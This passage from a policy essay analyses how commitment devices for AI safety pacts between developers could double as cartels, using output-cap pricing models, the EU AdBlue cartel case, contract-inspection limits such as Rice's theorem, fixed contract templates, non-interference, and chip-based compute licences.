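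It seems possible for a device to enforce a release delay without enforcing market terms. Felstead discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes when agreed safety thresholds are met. In one version, a single outside auditor tests every firm's models and triggers the pauses, so firms have less room to prolong a pause just because their old models are selling well. However, Felstead points out that one firm's failed test would still reduce another firm's output. A narrower clause could release each firm from the pause as soon as its own model passed, but it would relieve less of the pressure to race, because a firm that passed quickly could pull ahead.

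### How an output cap raises prices

The cap on computing power for serving users is much harder to rewrite. Take a market in which the price P of a subscription depends on the total number Q that the firms sell:

P = 100 − Q

Two firms sell identical subscriptions that cost 10 each to supply, and buyers go to whichever firm is cheaper. If one firm charges 40, the other can charge 39 and take every customer, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches 10. At that price they sell 90 subscriptions between them and make no profit.

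Suppose a device caps each firm at 30 subscriptions. Buyers will take 60 subscriptions at a price of 40. Neither firm gains by charging less, since it already sells all it is allowed to. If firm A charges a higher price p, buyers take B's 30 first, which leaves A with 70 − p customers and a profit of (p − 10)(70 − p). That profit is highest at p = 40, so A doesn't gain by charging more either. With a cap of 22.5 each, the same reasoning gives a price of 55, which is what a monopolist would charge.

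| Cap on each firm | Price | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | Between 18 and 30 | 800 on average |
| 30 | 40 | 1,800 |
| 22.5 | 55 | 2,025 |

The contract behind the last row includes no price, yet it earns the firms as much as a perfect price cartel would. Buyers lose about 3,040 compared with a market without caps, 1.5 times what the firms gain.

The row for a cap of 50 is perhaps more worrying, because that cap looks harmless. Together the firms could sell 100 subscriptions, more than the 90 that buyers would take at cost. But neither firm can serve the whole market, so each can raise its price and still sell to the buyers its rival cannot serve. The firms vary their prices unpredictably within the range, since a rival could slightly undercut a predictable price. In this model, a cap leaves the price at 10 only if each firm can still serve all 90 buyers.

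These results come from Kreps and Scheinkman's *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (1983). In their model, two firms first build capacity, then see how much the other has built, and then set prices. Although the firms compete on price, they reach the outcome that Cournot, a nineteenth-century economist, predicted for firms that choose quantities and let the market set the price. In the example, each firm sells 30 units at a price of 40.

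Firms that chose their own capacity would each build more than 22.5. If B built 22.5, A would do best to build 33.75, which would earn it about 1,139 instead of about 1,013. B has the same incentive. The firms therefore need a commitment device to raise the price from 40 to 55, and an enforceable cap on serving compute would give them one.

The model rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the firms and their products are identical, that each extra unit of capacity costs something to build, and that demand falls at a steady or increasing rate as the price rises. AI models are not identical, but *On the Relationship Between Quantity Precommitment and Cournot Games* finds a similar link between the two kinds of competition for differentiated products, under certain conditions. Kreps and Scheinkman also deny that their model accurately describes any important real market. They wanted to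 show that the result of competition depends on what firms choose and when they choose it.

They describe their assumption about which buyers get the cheaper firm's limited supply as "not innocuous". In their model, the buyers who value the product most get it first. Davidson and Deneckere (1986) reached more competitive outcomes than Cournot's, according to Roerade's student thesis. But the firms in that model choose their own capacities, whereas a device would hold firms to an agreed figure. If the cheaper firm instead served a random sample of buyers, caps of 30 would lead to prices of 40 or more, and caps of 22.5 would still lead to 55. So the danger from an agreed cap doesn't depend on which buyers are served first.

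A cap on computing power is a looser limit than a cap on subscriptions, because engineers keep finding ways to serve more users with the same chips. If the same chips could serve twice as many users, a cap that had allowed 22.5 subscriptions would allow 45, and the price would fall to between 21 and 33. That is still well above cost, and the firms could agree to tighten the cap.

A general cap on running copies should stay off the list. Fewer copies of a dangerous model could do less damage, but a clause could limit just the copies of a model that has failed a test and leave the firm free to serve customers with its other models. A general cap adds little safety beyond that and can raise the price of everything the firms sell.

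The same arithmetic explains why the table lists a minimum share for safety research as acceptable only if the share is small. Suppose each firm owns enough chips to serve 45 subscribers and can't get more for a year. A clause that reserved half of them for safety research would leave each firm able to serve 22.5, and the price would be 55. Each entry on the list therefore needs a permitted range for its numbers as well as a description of the clause.

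A training compute cap is less of a problem if it counts only training. Firms could then use their spare chips to serve more customers, which would tend to lower prices. If the cap counted all of a firm's computing power, it would be an output cap again.

### What firms gain from a capability limit

A uniform capability limit affects prices differently. Suppose each buyer wants one subscription and values the leading firm's model at 100 and the follower's at 80. Each costs 10 to supply. The follower can cut its price to 10, which would leave a buyer 70 better off. The leader has to match that benefit, so it can charge at most 30. At that price it wins every customer and earns 20 from each.

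If a limit holds both models to a value of 80, buyers have no reason to prefer either firm, and competition drives both prices down to 10. The leader loses its profit of 20 per customer, or 20 million across a million customers, while the follower still earns nothing from sales. Together, the two firms gain from the limit only if it saves them more than 20 million in research costs, and the leader won't sign unless its own savings cover its loss or the follower compensates it.

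An output cap raises firms' profits by making their product scarce. But a uniform capability limit makes their products more alike, which usually intensifies price competition. Two firms that wanted only to raise prices would therefore choose a clause like the output cap over a capability limit.

But the research savings could be very large, because developers spend heavily to stay ahead of one another. Buyers can also lose without any rise in price. In the example, they are 70 better off with or without the limit, but only because the follower was stuck at 80. If the follower would have caught up without the limit, buyers would soon have had a model worth 100 for 10, so the limit would leave each of them 20 worse off. The subscribers in the lawsuit that AP reported allege this kind of loss.

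The limit also has to be the same for both firms. Suppose the clause allows the leader to reach 100 but holds the follower to 80, perhaps on the grounds that the leader has better safeguards. The leader can then keep charging 30 for as long as the pact lasts, without fear that the follower will catch up. That comes close to dividing the market, with the better product reserved for one firm. A regulator might have good reasons to treat the two firms differently, but rivals shouldn't be able to write that difference into a contract with each other.

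In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a related cap on how capable the AI that companies use to automate AI research may be. The cap could rise over time. It applies to tools inside the firm, so it wouldn't directly take any product off sale. But it could save both firms money and delay better products, and it raises the same question about research.

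### When firms collude on research and compete on price

Economists call it semicollusion when firms collude on one or more choices, such as research or advertising, and compete on others, such as price (Steen and Sørgard, *Semicollusion*, 2009). Two AI developers that kept to an agreed capability limit but still competed for customers would fit this definition.

The survey describes a model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin in which two firms first decide how much to spend on research that lowers their costs, and then compete. The effect of coordinating their research depends on how much each firm's discoveries help its rival. The figures below apply the model's formulas to the market from the output cap example, with P = 100 − Q and a starting unit cost of 10. The firms now choose quantities in the second stage, and a firm spends 5x² on research to lower its unit cost by x.

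| How much discoveries help the rival | Each firm's own cost reduction: separate → coordinated research | Price: separate → coordinated research |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.2 → 2.0 | 37.2 → 38.6 |
| As much as the discoverer | 2.1 → 4.4 | 37.2 → 34.1 |

When discoveries stay secret, much of each firm's research only takes customers from the other firm. If the firms coordinate, they do less of it, and buyers pay more. When discoveries spread, each firm working alone does too little research because its rival gets half the benefit. Coordination then leads them to do more, and buyers pay less. The firms profit from coordinating in both cases, so no one can tell from their willingness to sign which case they are in.

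The model supports the clauses on the list that require firms to do more safety research and share the results. It gives weaker support to clauses that limit research on capabilities, at least where firms keep their methods secret. However, the model leaves out disasters and measures progress only by lower costs, so it can show that firms would save money by slowing down together, but not whether the benefits of the slowdown would outweigh the losses to everyone else.

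A restriction can also both protect the public and raise profits. The United States banned cigarette advertising on television in 1970, and Steen and Sørgard cite research arguing that the ban raised tobacco companies' profits by freeing them from an expensive fight over market shares. So a capability limit isn't necessarily a sham just because it turns out to be profitable.

Firms tend to compete on whatever an agreement leaves open. Germany's coal producers formed a legal cartel in 1919 and gave each member a share of total production based on its capacity. Members built more capacity to earn larger shares, until the industry's capacity was about 25 per cent above its highest output in a boom. An AI pact that gave each firm an allowance in proportion to the chips it owned could similarly set off a race to buy chips.

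Firms that agree to limit one kind of competition may then want to limit the kind that replaces it. *Coordinated Rebate Reductions and Semi-collusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2025) reports that when Swedish fuel retailers colluded on pump prices, they began competing on rebates, and then colluded on rebates too. Developers that had accepted a capability limit might ask for an agreement on marketing budgets or free subscriptions, and argue that the limit would collapse without it. The people who maintain the list of enforceable terms should expect such requests. They should also know that cooperation on research can make it easier to sustain a price agreement outside the device, since a firm that undercuts its partner risks losing both the cooperation and the price agreement.

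### The carmakers' agreement on tank sizes

In 2021, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined German carmakers over an agreement that looked purely technical. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. A car can remove them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust from a separate tank, which someone has to refill.

From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) agreed on the size of these tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use, and exchanged sensitive information about all this. Neither number looks sinister, but together they limit how well a car can clean its exhaust. If a tank holds 16 litres and has to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use only one litre per 1,000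 kilometres, even if a larger dose would remove more of the gas. (These figures are made up.)

The Commission found that the carmakers had the technology to clean better than the law required and had colluded to avoid competing on it. It did not decide whether their cars met the legal standard. It classified the agreement as a restriction "by object", so it didn't have to prove actual harm to competition. EU law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development, but the Commission had never based a cartel decision on that alone.

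The fines came to €875,189,000. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million, as OCCRP reported in *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations*. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission cut the fines by 20 per cent because the case was the first of its kind, and by another 10 per cent because the companies settled.

BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says the talks were meant to make refilling convenient for customers and had no influence on the company's products. Even if that is true, it was no defence, because a restriction by object is illegal whether or not the firms carry it out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes.

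A list of banned market terms would have let the agreement through, because the agreement set no prices or sales quotas and divided no customers. A list of permitted terms could have let it through too, if one of its entries was "technical standards for exhaust equipment". The carmakers had also standardised the neck of the AdBlue tank so that every bottle and pump would fit, and the Commission did not object to that. A reviewer who saw both clauses in the same contract could easily have taken them for the same kind of term.

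A test based on prices would also have missed the problem. In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimated the cartel's effects with a model of the European car market from 2007 to 2018. Car buyers and carmakers both gained from the collusion, but the added pollution left society as a whole €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion worse off. Two AI developers could do something similar by agreeing to skip an expensive safety test and passing some of the savings on to customers. The list has to exclude agreements to be less careful, even when customers would welcome them.

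The Commission left something close to a list of permitted terms. In a guidance letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021), its competition department named eight kinds of cooperation between the carmakers that it saw no reason to act against, and explained why. The companies could set minimum quality requirements for parts because each remained free to demand more. They could focus their joint work on one cleaning system because each could still develop others. They could discuss the warnings that tell drivers to refill AdBlue because these were unlikely to affect which car a customer chose. They could share data on expected AdBlue demand to plan its supply, but only in anonymous, combined form. They could also agree on a position about future laws, provided that they didn't use the discussions to coordinate their market conduct.

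Most of these reasons could become rules for a device. The most useful is that a firm must remain free to be more careful than the agreement requires. That rule would allow a minimum tank size but not a fixed one. A reviewer could apply it without knowing what the carmakers intended, but would have to know that a larger tank allows cleaner exhaust. Reviewers of AI clauses would need similar technical knowledge. They would also have to read clauses together, because the tank size did its harm in combination with the refill distance.

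A later case suggests that the rule should cover publicity too. In 2025 the Commission fined carmakers €458 million over an agreement about recycling old cars. Bird & Bird's *How could this happen?* explains that the companies had restricted what they told buyers about recycling, which weakened their incentive to do more than the law required. The firm's lawyers point out that in both cases the companies had cooperated legally for years, and only a few parts of their discussions were illegal. The Commission also fined the carmakers' trade association €500,000 for organising meetings and contacts, according to Euronews (2025). AI developers might be tempted by a similar clause barring each of them from advertising better safety results than its rivals. They could defend it as a way to prevent misleading claims, but it would remove one of the main commercial rewards for being safer.

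Release delays and capability limits fit the rule less neatly because they set maximums. They limit technical development, which is what the Commission objected to in the car case. The carmakers, though, capped a precaution, whereas a capability limit is supposed to cap a hazard. The list could permit caps on hazards and refuse caps on precautions, but someone would have to decide which abilities count as hazards. The firms shouldn't make that decision, since they could describe almost any improvement as dangerous when they would rather not pay for it.

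The decision is easier when a term limits a narrow ability. Very few legitimate customers would pay more for a model that could help them make a biological weapon, so firms have little to gain commercially from agreeing to keep that ability low. A limit on general ability affects nearly everything customers pay for. The list should therefore use the narrowest limit that would address the danger, and broader limits should require more outside evidence. Some dangers may come from general ability itself, and a narrow limit wouldn't be enough for those.

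## Restricting the contract code, its inputs and its penalties

A list of permitted terms restricts nothing until software applies it. The simplest plan would be to let firms write any smart contract they like and have a program check each one against the list before the contract takes effect.

Some competition lawyers have asked for something similar. Schrepel ends his study of blockchain cartels by calling for a "law is code" approach, in which competition authorities hire software developers, learn to analyse code and work with the people who build blockchains. In *Is Blockchain the Death of Antitrust Law?* (2019), he calls a related method "regulatory infiltration". He thinks simpler fixes, such as giving a regulator its own node on the blockchain, would either fail or spoil what makes the technology useful. That objection is weaker for a commitment device with a handful of users, who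 could accept supervision as a condition of using it.

Schrepel and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argue in *Blockchain Code as Antitrust* (2021) that a blockchain with nobody in charge can supplement antitrust law where the law doesn't reach, for example between countries that ignore each other's court judgments. No company can change the rules of such a blockchain to suit itself. They want authorities to protect these blockchains with supervised trials, and then with lasting exemptions if the trials go well. Despite the title, they don't propose writing antitrust bans into smart contracts, which run on blockchains such as Ethereum.

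They accept that price fixing may become more common, but expect the benefits to outweigh the harm. Their design protects users from one dominant firm but does little to stop two firms from colluding, which is the danger with a safety device. They also cite an estimate that authorities have detected only 10 to 33 per cent of cartels since the Second World War, which is a good reason to build some prevention into the code.

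### What a program can't find out about another program

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 limits what a program that checks contracts can do. It applies to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than of its code, that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether it has such a property.

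No program can determine, for every possible contract, whether the payments depend on a price. If such a program existed, it could also be used to determine whether any other program ever stops. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. A contract could run this search and, only after it ends, confiscate firm A's deposit if A charges less than $20. The payments would then depend on A's price if the search ends and not otherwise, so checking the contract for price dependence would show whether the search ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs, so a perfect contract inspector can't exist.

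The same difficulty affects ordinary security checks. A contract can call a second contract, which may call the first one back before the first has finished running. *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts* (2018) uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide, for every contract, whether such callbacks can affect the result.

Real blockchains make the problem slightly easier. Each step on Ethereum costs a fee called gas, and every transaction has a gas limit, so every run eventually stops. An inspector could then try every input in principle, but not in practice, because a single Ethereum number has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A contract can also get around the gas limit by saving its progress and continuing in a later transaction.

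Rice's theorem only rules out an inspector that always gives an answer and is always right. An inspector that sometimes returns "undecided" can be reliable, as long as the device refuses undecided contracts as well as bad ones. Alternatively, firms could be required to submit a proof that their contract does not depend on prices. Such a proof may be hard to find, but a computer can check it mechanically.

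Such proofs now take much less work to produce. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek 2026) presents proofs about eight contracts on Ethereum. AI agents wrote the proofs in fifteen days under one person's direction, using existing tools. One of the contracts holds about 2.16 million ether. Its proof shows that a customer who meets certain conditions can withdraw money, and gives a formula for the exact gas cost. The formula matched all 3,748 comparable withdrawals in a stretch of 30,000 blocks.

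These proofs cover the compiled code that the blockchain runs, and a reviewer of safety contracts should require proofs that do the same. In July 2023, attackers used callbacks to take tens of millions of dollars from Curve, a currency exchange. The programmers had specified one lock shared by all the sensitive functions, but the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, had produced a separate lock for each. Someone who read only the source code would have thought the contract was safe.

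Baek found that the bottleneck had moved from writing proofs to knowing that the proved statements meant what they should. That would be a serious problem here, because a proof that a contract ignores the input labelled "price" doesn't stop the contract from using prices if someone feeds them into the input labelled "safety score".

### Weaker languages and fixed templates

Another approach is to take away the power that makes contracts hard to inspect. Marlowe is a small language for financial contracts on the Cardano blockchain. IOHK's *Marlowe language guide* lists its six constructs:

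- Pay moves money from an account in the contract.
- If chooses between two continuations.
- When waits for a deposit, a choice or a notification, up to a deadline.
- Let saves a value for later.
- Assert gives a warning if a condition is false.
- Close refunds whatever is left.

As Cardano's *Get started with Marlowe* notes, the language has no loops or recursion, and every wait has a deadline, so every contract ends.

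Lamela Seijas, Nemish and colleagues describe a simple loan in *Marlowe*. Alice deposits 850 coins by a deadline and the contract passes them to Bob, who is supposed to repay 1,000 by a later deadline. If he doesn't, the contract closes and Alice loses her money. Marlowe can't make anyone pay, so a pact written in it has to collect deposits at the start.

Because a Marlowe contract is finite, a computer can decide before it runs whether it has a given property, and produce a counterexample if it doesn't. Lamela Seijas and colleagues built software that turns a contract into logical conditions and searches for a series of deposits and choices that would lead to a faulty payment, such as one that the account can't cover. A purpose-limited device could use the same technique to search for two runs of a contract that differ only in a price but end in different payments. Marlowe contracts also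 all run on one program, the interpreter. Designers could build their restrictions into that program, and a competition authority could watch for contracts that use it and read their remaining terms on the blockchain.

Marlowe and Simplicity, two languages without loops, restrict how a contract computes but not what it is about. Marlowe makes contracts easier to inspect, but they can still be harmful. Its language guide suggests using *Let* to save the current price of oil, and a price cartel needs only three constructs: *When* the oracle reports A's price, *If* it is below $20, *Pay* A's deposit to B. Simplicity can express any function with a finite range of inputs and outputs (O'Connor, 2017), including a table with a penalty for every price.

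*Scilla* (2018) describes a contract language in which each step must finish, but a contract can send itself messages that start further steps, so without some other limit it could still run for ever. A device that relies on a weak language should therefore stop its contracts from calling themselves or one another.

Fixed templates restrict the subject directly. Experts write one contract for each type of clause on the permitted-terms list and prove what it does, and the firms only fill in the blanks. Rice's theorem is then no obstacle, because nobody has to inspect unfamiliar code. The device refuses it. (The firms could still copy the code and run it elsewhere without the limits.)

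These restrictions reduce flexibility. IOG's *Marlowe* points out that Marlowe contracts have limits on their duration and number of participants, whereas contracts in Plutus, Cardano's general-purpose language, do not. A pact written in Marlowe would need replacing whenever another developer joined. Templates are even more rigid, and if a new hazard appeared that none of them covered, the firms would have to wait for a new template.

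This probably hurts a safety pact less than it would hurt a cartel. Schrepel suggests that parties who want some flexibility can automate part of an agreement and leave the rest to a legal contract. A lawful safety pact could do that and enforce the contract in court, which a cartel can't do.

### Keeping market data out

A contract that receives no price data can't punish a firm for charging a low price. In one of Schrepel's imagined cartels, a smart contract expels any member that sells at 20 per cent below the agreed price for more than a week. In another, members leave automatically if a partner's sales rise by more than 30 per cent. Both contracts need a live feed of prices or sales, so a device without one can't run either, however the code is written.

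In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property called *non-interference*, which captures this idea. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can observe. On a military computer, for example, people handling secret files shouldn't affect anything that ordinary users see. For a commitment device, let s stand for the safety data, m for the market data, and f(s, m) for everything the device does in response, including penalties, messages and their timing. The device has the property if, for every s and every pair m and m′,

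f(s, m) = f(s, m′)

Suppose a device confiscates a deposit when a laboratory releases a model that failed a safety test. If the model passed, the laboratory should keep its deposit whether it charges $20 or $15. Rice's theorem makes it hard to verify that the price has no effect on what arbitrary code does. But a designer can guarantee this by leaving out any connection through which market information, such as the price, could reach the device. Decentralised contact-tracing apps similarly protected people's contacts by never collecting them centrally.

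Any device that can enforce a price floor violates the condition, because its penalty has to change when the price does. The condition is therefore necessary if firms can write their own terms. With fixed templates, it is a little stricter than it needs to be, because it also rules out a fine of 5 per cent of the offender's revenue, which would not fix anyone's price. Designers would lose fairly little by giving up such fines, since an outside body could require larger deposits from larger firms at the start.

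The condition isn't sufficient, because a safety variable can also measure output. Suppose each laboratory screens every customer conversation for dangerous requests and reports how many it screened. This safety count also measures how much the laboratory sells, so capping it would raise prices in the same way as capping the computing power used to serve users. Buyers would then pay a cartel price even though no price enters the device and f(s, m) = f(s, m′).

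Someone therefore has to check how closely each proposed measurement tracks sales. A model's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge barely tracks them, while the electricity use of a data centre that serves customers tracks them closely. Sometimes a different form of the same measurement solves the problem. For example, the *share* of filtered conversations that were dangerous is more informative about risk than the total and reveals much less about sales.

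It also matters who supplies the measurements. In Marlowe, an oracle is just another participant who chooses a number, and participants can transfer their roles while a contract is running. If a commitment device worked like that, a firm could buy the oracle's role and enter prices as test scores. Sun and colleagues warn that agents have reason to bribe a mediator to misreport, and that the mediator runs little risk because no single agent can prove it cheated. They have in mind one agent deceiving the others, but if two colluding firms bribed the mediator together, neither would want to expose it. So the measuring body's role shouldn't be transferable, its income shouldn't depend on the firms' goodwill, and someone outside the pact should be able to repeat its measurements.

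### Where the penalty goes

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies AI agents that can sign contracts with one another. Its first example is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between firms A and B, except that an agent that fails to cooperate pays the penalty to the other agent. If the payment is large enough, both agents want to sign and then cooperate.

They also prove a general result for games in which every agent can observe everything. If one agent can propose any contract that moves reward between the agents, and each of the others can veto it, rational agents always achieve the highest total reward available to the group. As with the commitment folk theorem, that total leaves out everyone who isn't a player, so for two sellers it is the monopoly profit.

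Payments are especially useful to a cartel whose members have different costs. Suppose that in the market from the output-cap example, where P = 100 − Q, a subscription costs firm A 10 to supply and firm B 30. Under competition, A charges just under 30, sells about 70 subscriptions and earns about 1,400, while B sells nothing. If B promised to stay out, A could charge 55, sell 45 and earn 2,025, so it could bribe B with up to about 625 of the extra profit. If A paid B 300, both firms would gain, and buyers would lose about 1,440.

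The firms could pay the bribe through a safety device. They could sign a trivial safety term, such as one requiring A to file a report on the first of each month or pay B a penalty of 300. A would then file a day late whenever B had stayed out of the market. The device would receive no market data and would satisfy non-interference. It couldn't force A to keep paying, so the cartel would still need some trust, but each payment would look like a routine fine.

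This method no longer works if forfeited deposits go to a third party. The change needn't weaken deterrence, because in the payoff table for firms A and B, the penalty has to exceed 2 whether or not the other firm receives it. The recipient should be one whose income neither firm cares about, such as a national treasury. A research fund that both firms already support would be a poor choice, because they could reduce their own contributions by the amount of the fines.

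The restriction rules out compensation, which some good agreements need. In one of Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and the others pay the cleaner for each piece of waste. A selfish agent wouldn't agree to clean for nothing. In another experiment, an ambulance pays the cars in front to let it through. A capability limit can also require compensation, since the leading developer may give up much more than the others. If its rivals can't pay it, a government might have to, or the pact may fail. Christoffersen and colleagues also suggest limiting payments, but for fairness between the agents, and they accept that this may reduce the total reward.

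Pausing the offender's training run is the other penalty that moves no money between rivals, and it acts directly on the hazard. However, a long pause keeps a competitor's product off the market, so the template has to specify what ends the pause.

The experiments provide some evidence that agents can cooperate well with very few types of contract. Each game had one contract template, in which only a single amount could vary. In the river game, this was the payment for each piece of waste, between 0 and 0.2. In a game where overpicking stops apples from growing back, it was a charge of between 0 and 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby. Groups of two, four or eight agents first practised under randomly chosen amounts and then learned which amounts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, they nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained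 to direct every agent.

But the researchers wrote each template by hand, knowing what problem the agents had to solve, and judged the results only by the agents' own rewards. Picking fewer apples also reduces output, so if the agents had been selling the apples, someone would have had to ask how the charge affected buyers.

### A contract that caps training compute

The template below combines these restrictions. In it, firms A and B each promise to use no more than an agreed number of arithmetic operations to train a model. The figures are illustrative.

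| Field | Permitted values | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Registered AI developers | The firms |
| Cap for each model | 3 × 10²⁶, 10²⁷, 3 × 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ operations, the same for every party | The firms |
| Start | 1 January or 1 July | The firms |
| Length | 6 or 12 months | The firms |
| Deposit | $500 million from each party | An outside body |
| Daily reading for each party | "Within the cap", "over the cap" or "still training after a pause order" | An independent auditor |
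| Recipient of forfeited deposits | The national treasury | Nobody, since the template fixes it |

Suppose the firms choose a cap of 10²⁷ operations for six months from 1 January. The contract then works as follows:

1. Before the firms sign, the software rejects any value outside the table, any added text and any call to another contract.
2. Each firm pays its deposit by 1 January. If either payment is missing, the contract refunds the other and ends.
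3. Every day, the auditor adds up the operations that each firm has used on each model, including those used on any earlier model it builds on. The auditor then sends the contract a signed reading for each firm.
4. If a reading is "over the cap", the contract orders that firm to pause the training run until the outside body allows it to resume or the contract expires.
5. If the firm is still training a day later, the contract sends its deposit to the treasury. The other firm receives nothing.
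6. If no reading arrives for three days, the firm has to pause training until one does, but no money moves.
7. On 30 June, the contract returns the remaining deposits.

The readings have to be frequent. Suppose A trains on 500,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity. Together they perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second and reach the cap in about 58 days. A could then exceed the cap by about 1.7 per cent before a daily reading caught the overrun, or by about 12 per cent before a weekly one did. The readings don't include the totals, because B doesn't need to know how far A's training has got.

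When a reading is missing, the contract pauses instead of releasing or seizing the deposit, so an attacker can gain only a delay. Releasing the deposit would let a firm escape the penalty by obstructing the auditor, and seizing it would let a rival cause the loss by attacking the auditor's network.

A $500 million deposit deters a firm only if the firm expects to gain less than that by exceeding the cap. The firms are best placed to estimate that gain. But if they negotiated the deposit between themselves, they would be exchanging profit forecasts, so an outside body has to set the amount.

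Suppose A cuts its price from $20 to $15 in March and takes a third of B's customers. None of the fields or readings change, so the contract acts as it did before. A can also move chips from training to serving its new customers without getting closer to the cap.

This contract would be long but simple in Marlowe. The language has no loops, so six months of daily readings would take at least 181 nested steps, which another program could generate. Marlowe can only move money, so the pause order would have to reach the chips some other way.

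### Messages hidden in the numbers

The table allows only four caps because firms could use a free numerical field to send each other messages. Suppose they could choose any cap from 1.000 × 10²⁷ to 1.999 × 10²⁷ in steps of 0.001 × 10²⁷. A proposes 1.025, B replies with 1.022, and they sign at 1.024. They have used the last two digits to agree on a price of $24 a month, but anyone reading the record would see only two firms haggling over a tiny difference in computing power.

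Bidders have used the digits of their bids to send messages to rivals. In an American auction of radio licences in 1996 and 1997, the telephone company US West and a smaller firm, McLeod, were competing for licence number 378. US West placed bids ending in 378 on other licences that McLeod had seemed certain to win. McLeod understood the message and stopped bidding for number 378. The regulator later made bidders choose from a short list of amounts.

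A field with n permitted values can carry up to log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A cap chosen from a thousand permitted values can carry about 10 bits, and one chosen from four can carry 2. The start date and length in the template add one bit each, so a template with four permitted caps can carry 4 bits, which allows 16 possible contracts. Those contracts could divide a price range of $1 to $64 only into steps of $4.

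The firms could exchange more information by signing repeatedly. With a new contract every week, they could exchange 208 bits a year. Proposals can carry messages even if nobody signs them. The choice of signing date can too, since choosing one day out of thirty conveys almost 5 bits. The device should therefore fix the signing dates and limit the number of proposals as well as contracts.

These restrictions don't stop the firms from talking. Two executives can communicate far more in one phone call than through a year of coded caps, so coarse fields are a minor protection. They mainly prevent firms from negotiating prices inside an official record that their lawyers and a regulator have approved, where the negotiation would look like safety work.

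Having few permitted values also makes the device less precise. Suppose evaluators conclude that models become dangerous at about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. The firms can choose a cap of 10²⁷, which forbids a good deal of harmless work, or 3 × 10²⁷, which is too high. If one of them already has a model above the lower figure, they might not sign anything. Eight permitted values over the same range would bring neighbouring caps within a factor of about 1.6 of each other and require only one more bit of input.

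It may be better for the outside body to set the cap, to as many digits as it likes, because the firms can't send each other messages through a number they didn't choose. They would decide only whether to accept the cap, which conveys one bit of information. They would still want to tell the body which figure they preferred, so it should hear them separately and keep their answers confidential.

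## Limits enforced by AI chips, and who may change them

A smart contract can take firm A's deposit, but it can't stop A's training run. A limit built into the chips would stop the run, so nobody would have to guess how large the deposit needs to be. But developers also use their chips to serve customers, so a limit on chips can easily restrict sales too.

### Enclaves that prove which code they ran

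A secure enclave proves what it ran through *attestation*. The chip holds a secret signing key, which its maker installed and which never leaves the chip. Suppose firm B wants proof that firm A's enclave is running the agreed program:

1. B sends A's chip a random number, so that A can't reuse an old answer.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded. Changing a single character of the code would change the fingerprint.
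3. The chip signs the fingerprint and B's number with its secret key.
4. B checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program.

Attestation identifies code but doesn't block anything A does on other chips. An enclave can still withhold something valuable. For example, if a developer encrypts a model so that only an enclave running approved safeguards can decrypt it, nobody can run the model without those safeguards.

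Enclaves are already in wide use. Every iPhone contains one (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*), and Nvidia sells AI chips with a version called confidential computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, so it could not protect the training of any large model. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a server rack that protects 72 chips together. Physical security is still weak, and a developer that owns the data center has plenty of time to attack its servers. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from a server with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to its memory.

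A cartel could use an enclave too. Two firms could each send it their monthly sales, and it would report only whether either had exceeded its quota. As on a private blockchain, neither firm would have much evidence to offer a competition authority. But attestation can also help an authority that has reviewed the device's code, because the authority can use the fingerprint to confirm that every copy of the device still runs that version.

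### Licences for a set amount of work

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied *offline licensing*, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The licence could be a signed file that allows a set number of operations. The chip counts them down and stops at zero until the issuer signs another licence. The owner can deliver the file, so the chip needs no permanent connection to the issuer. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner could block any shutdown message.

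The licence measures total work and blocks everything beyond it. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or about 10²¹ in a month. If a month of service for one subscriber takes 10¹⁹ operations, the chip can serve about 100 subscribers. A monthly licence for 5 × 10²⁰ operations cuts that to 50. In general, a firm with N chips, a licence for L operations on each, and w operations per subscriber can serve at most

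Q = N · L / w

subscribers. If two firms fix the number of chips they use and agree on L, they have agreed on a ceiling for Q, and such a cap can raise prices without mentioning them. The renewal date makes the quota easy to maintain. If engineers find a way to halve w, the firms can halve L the next month.

A safer licence would allow unlimited work for three months, and the issuer would refuse to renew it only after a breach. Firms could no longer use L to set their output. A refusal would still cut off the offender's customers, unless the chip could keep running models that had already passed their tests.

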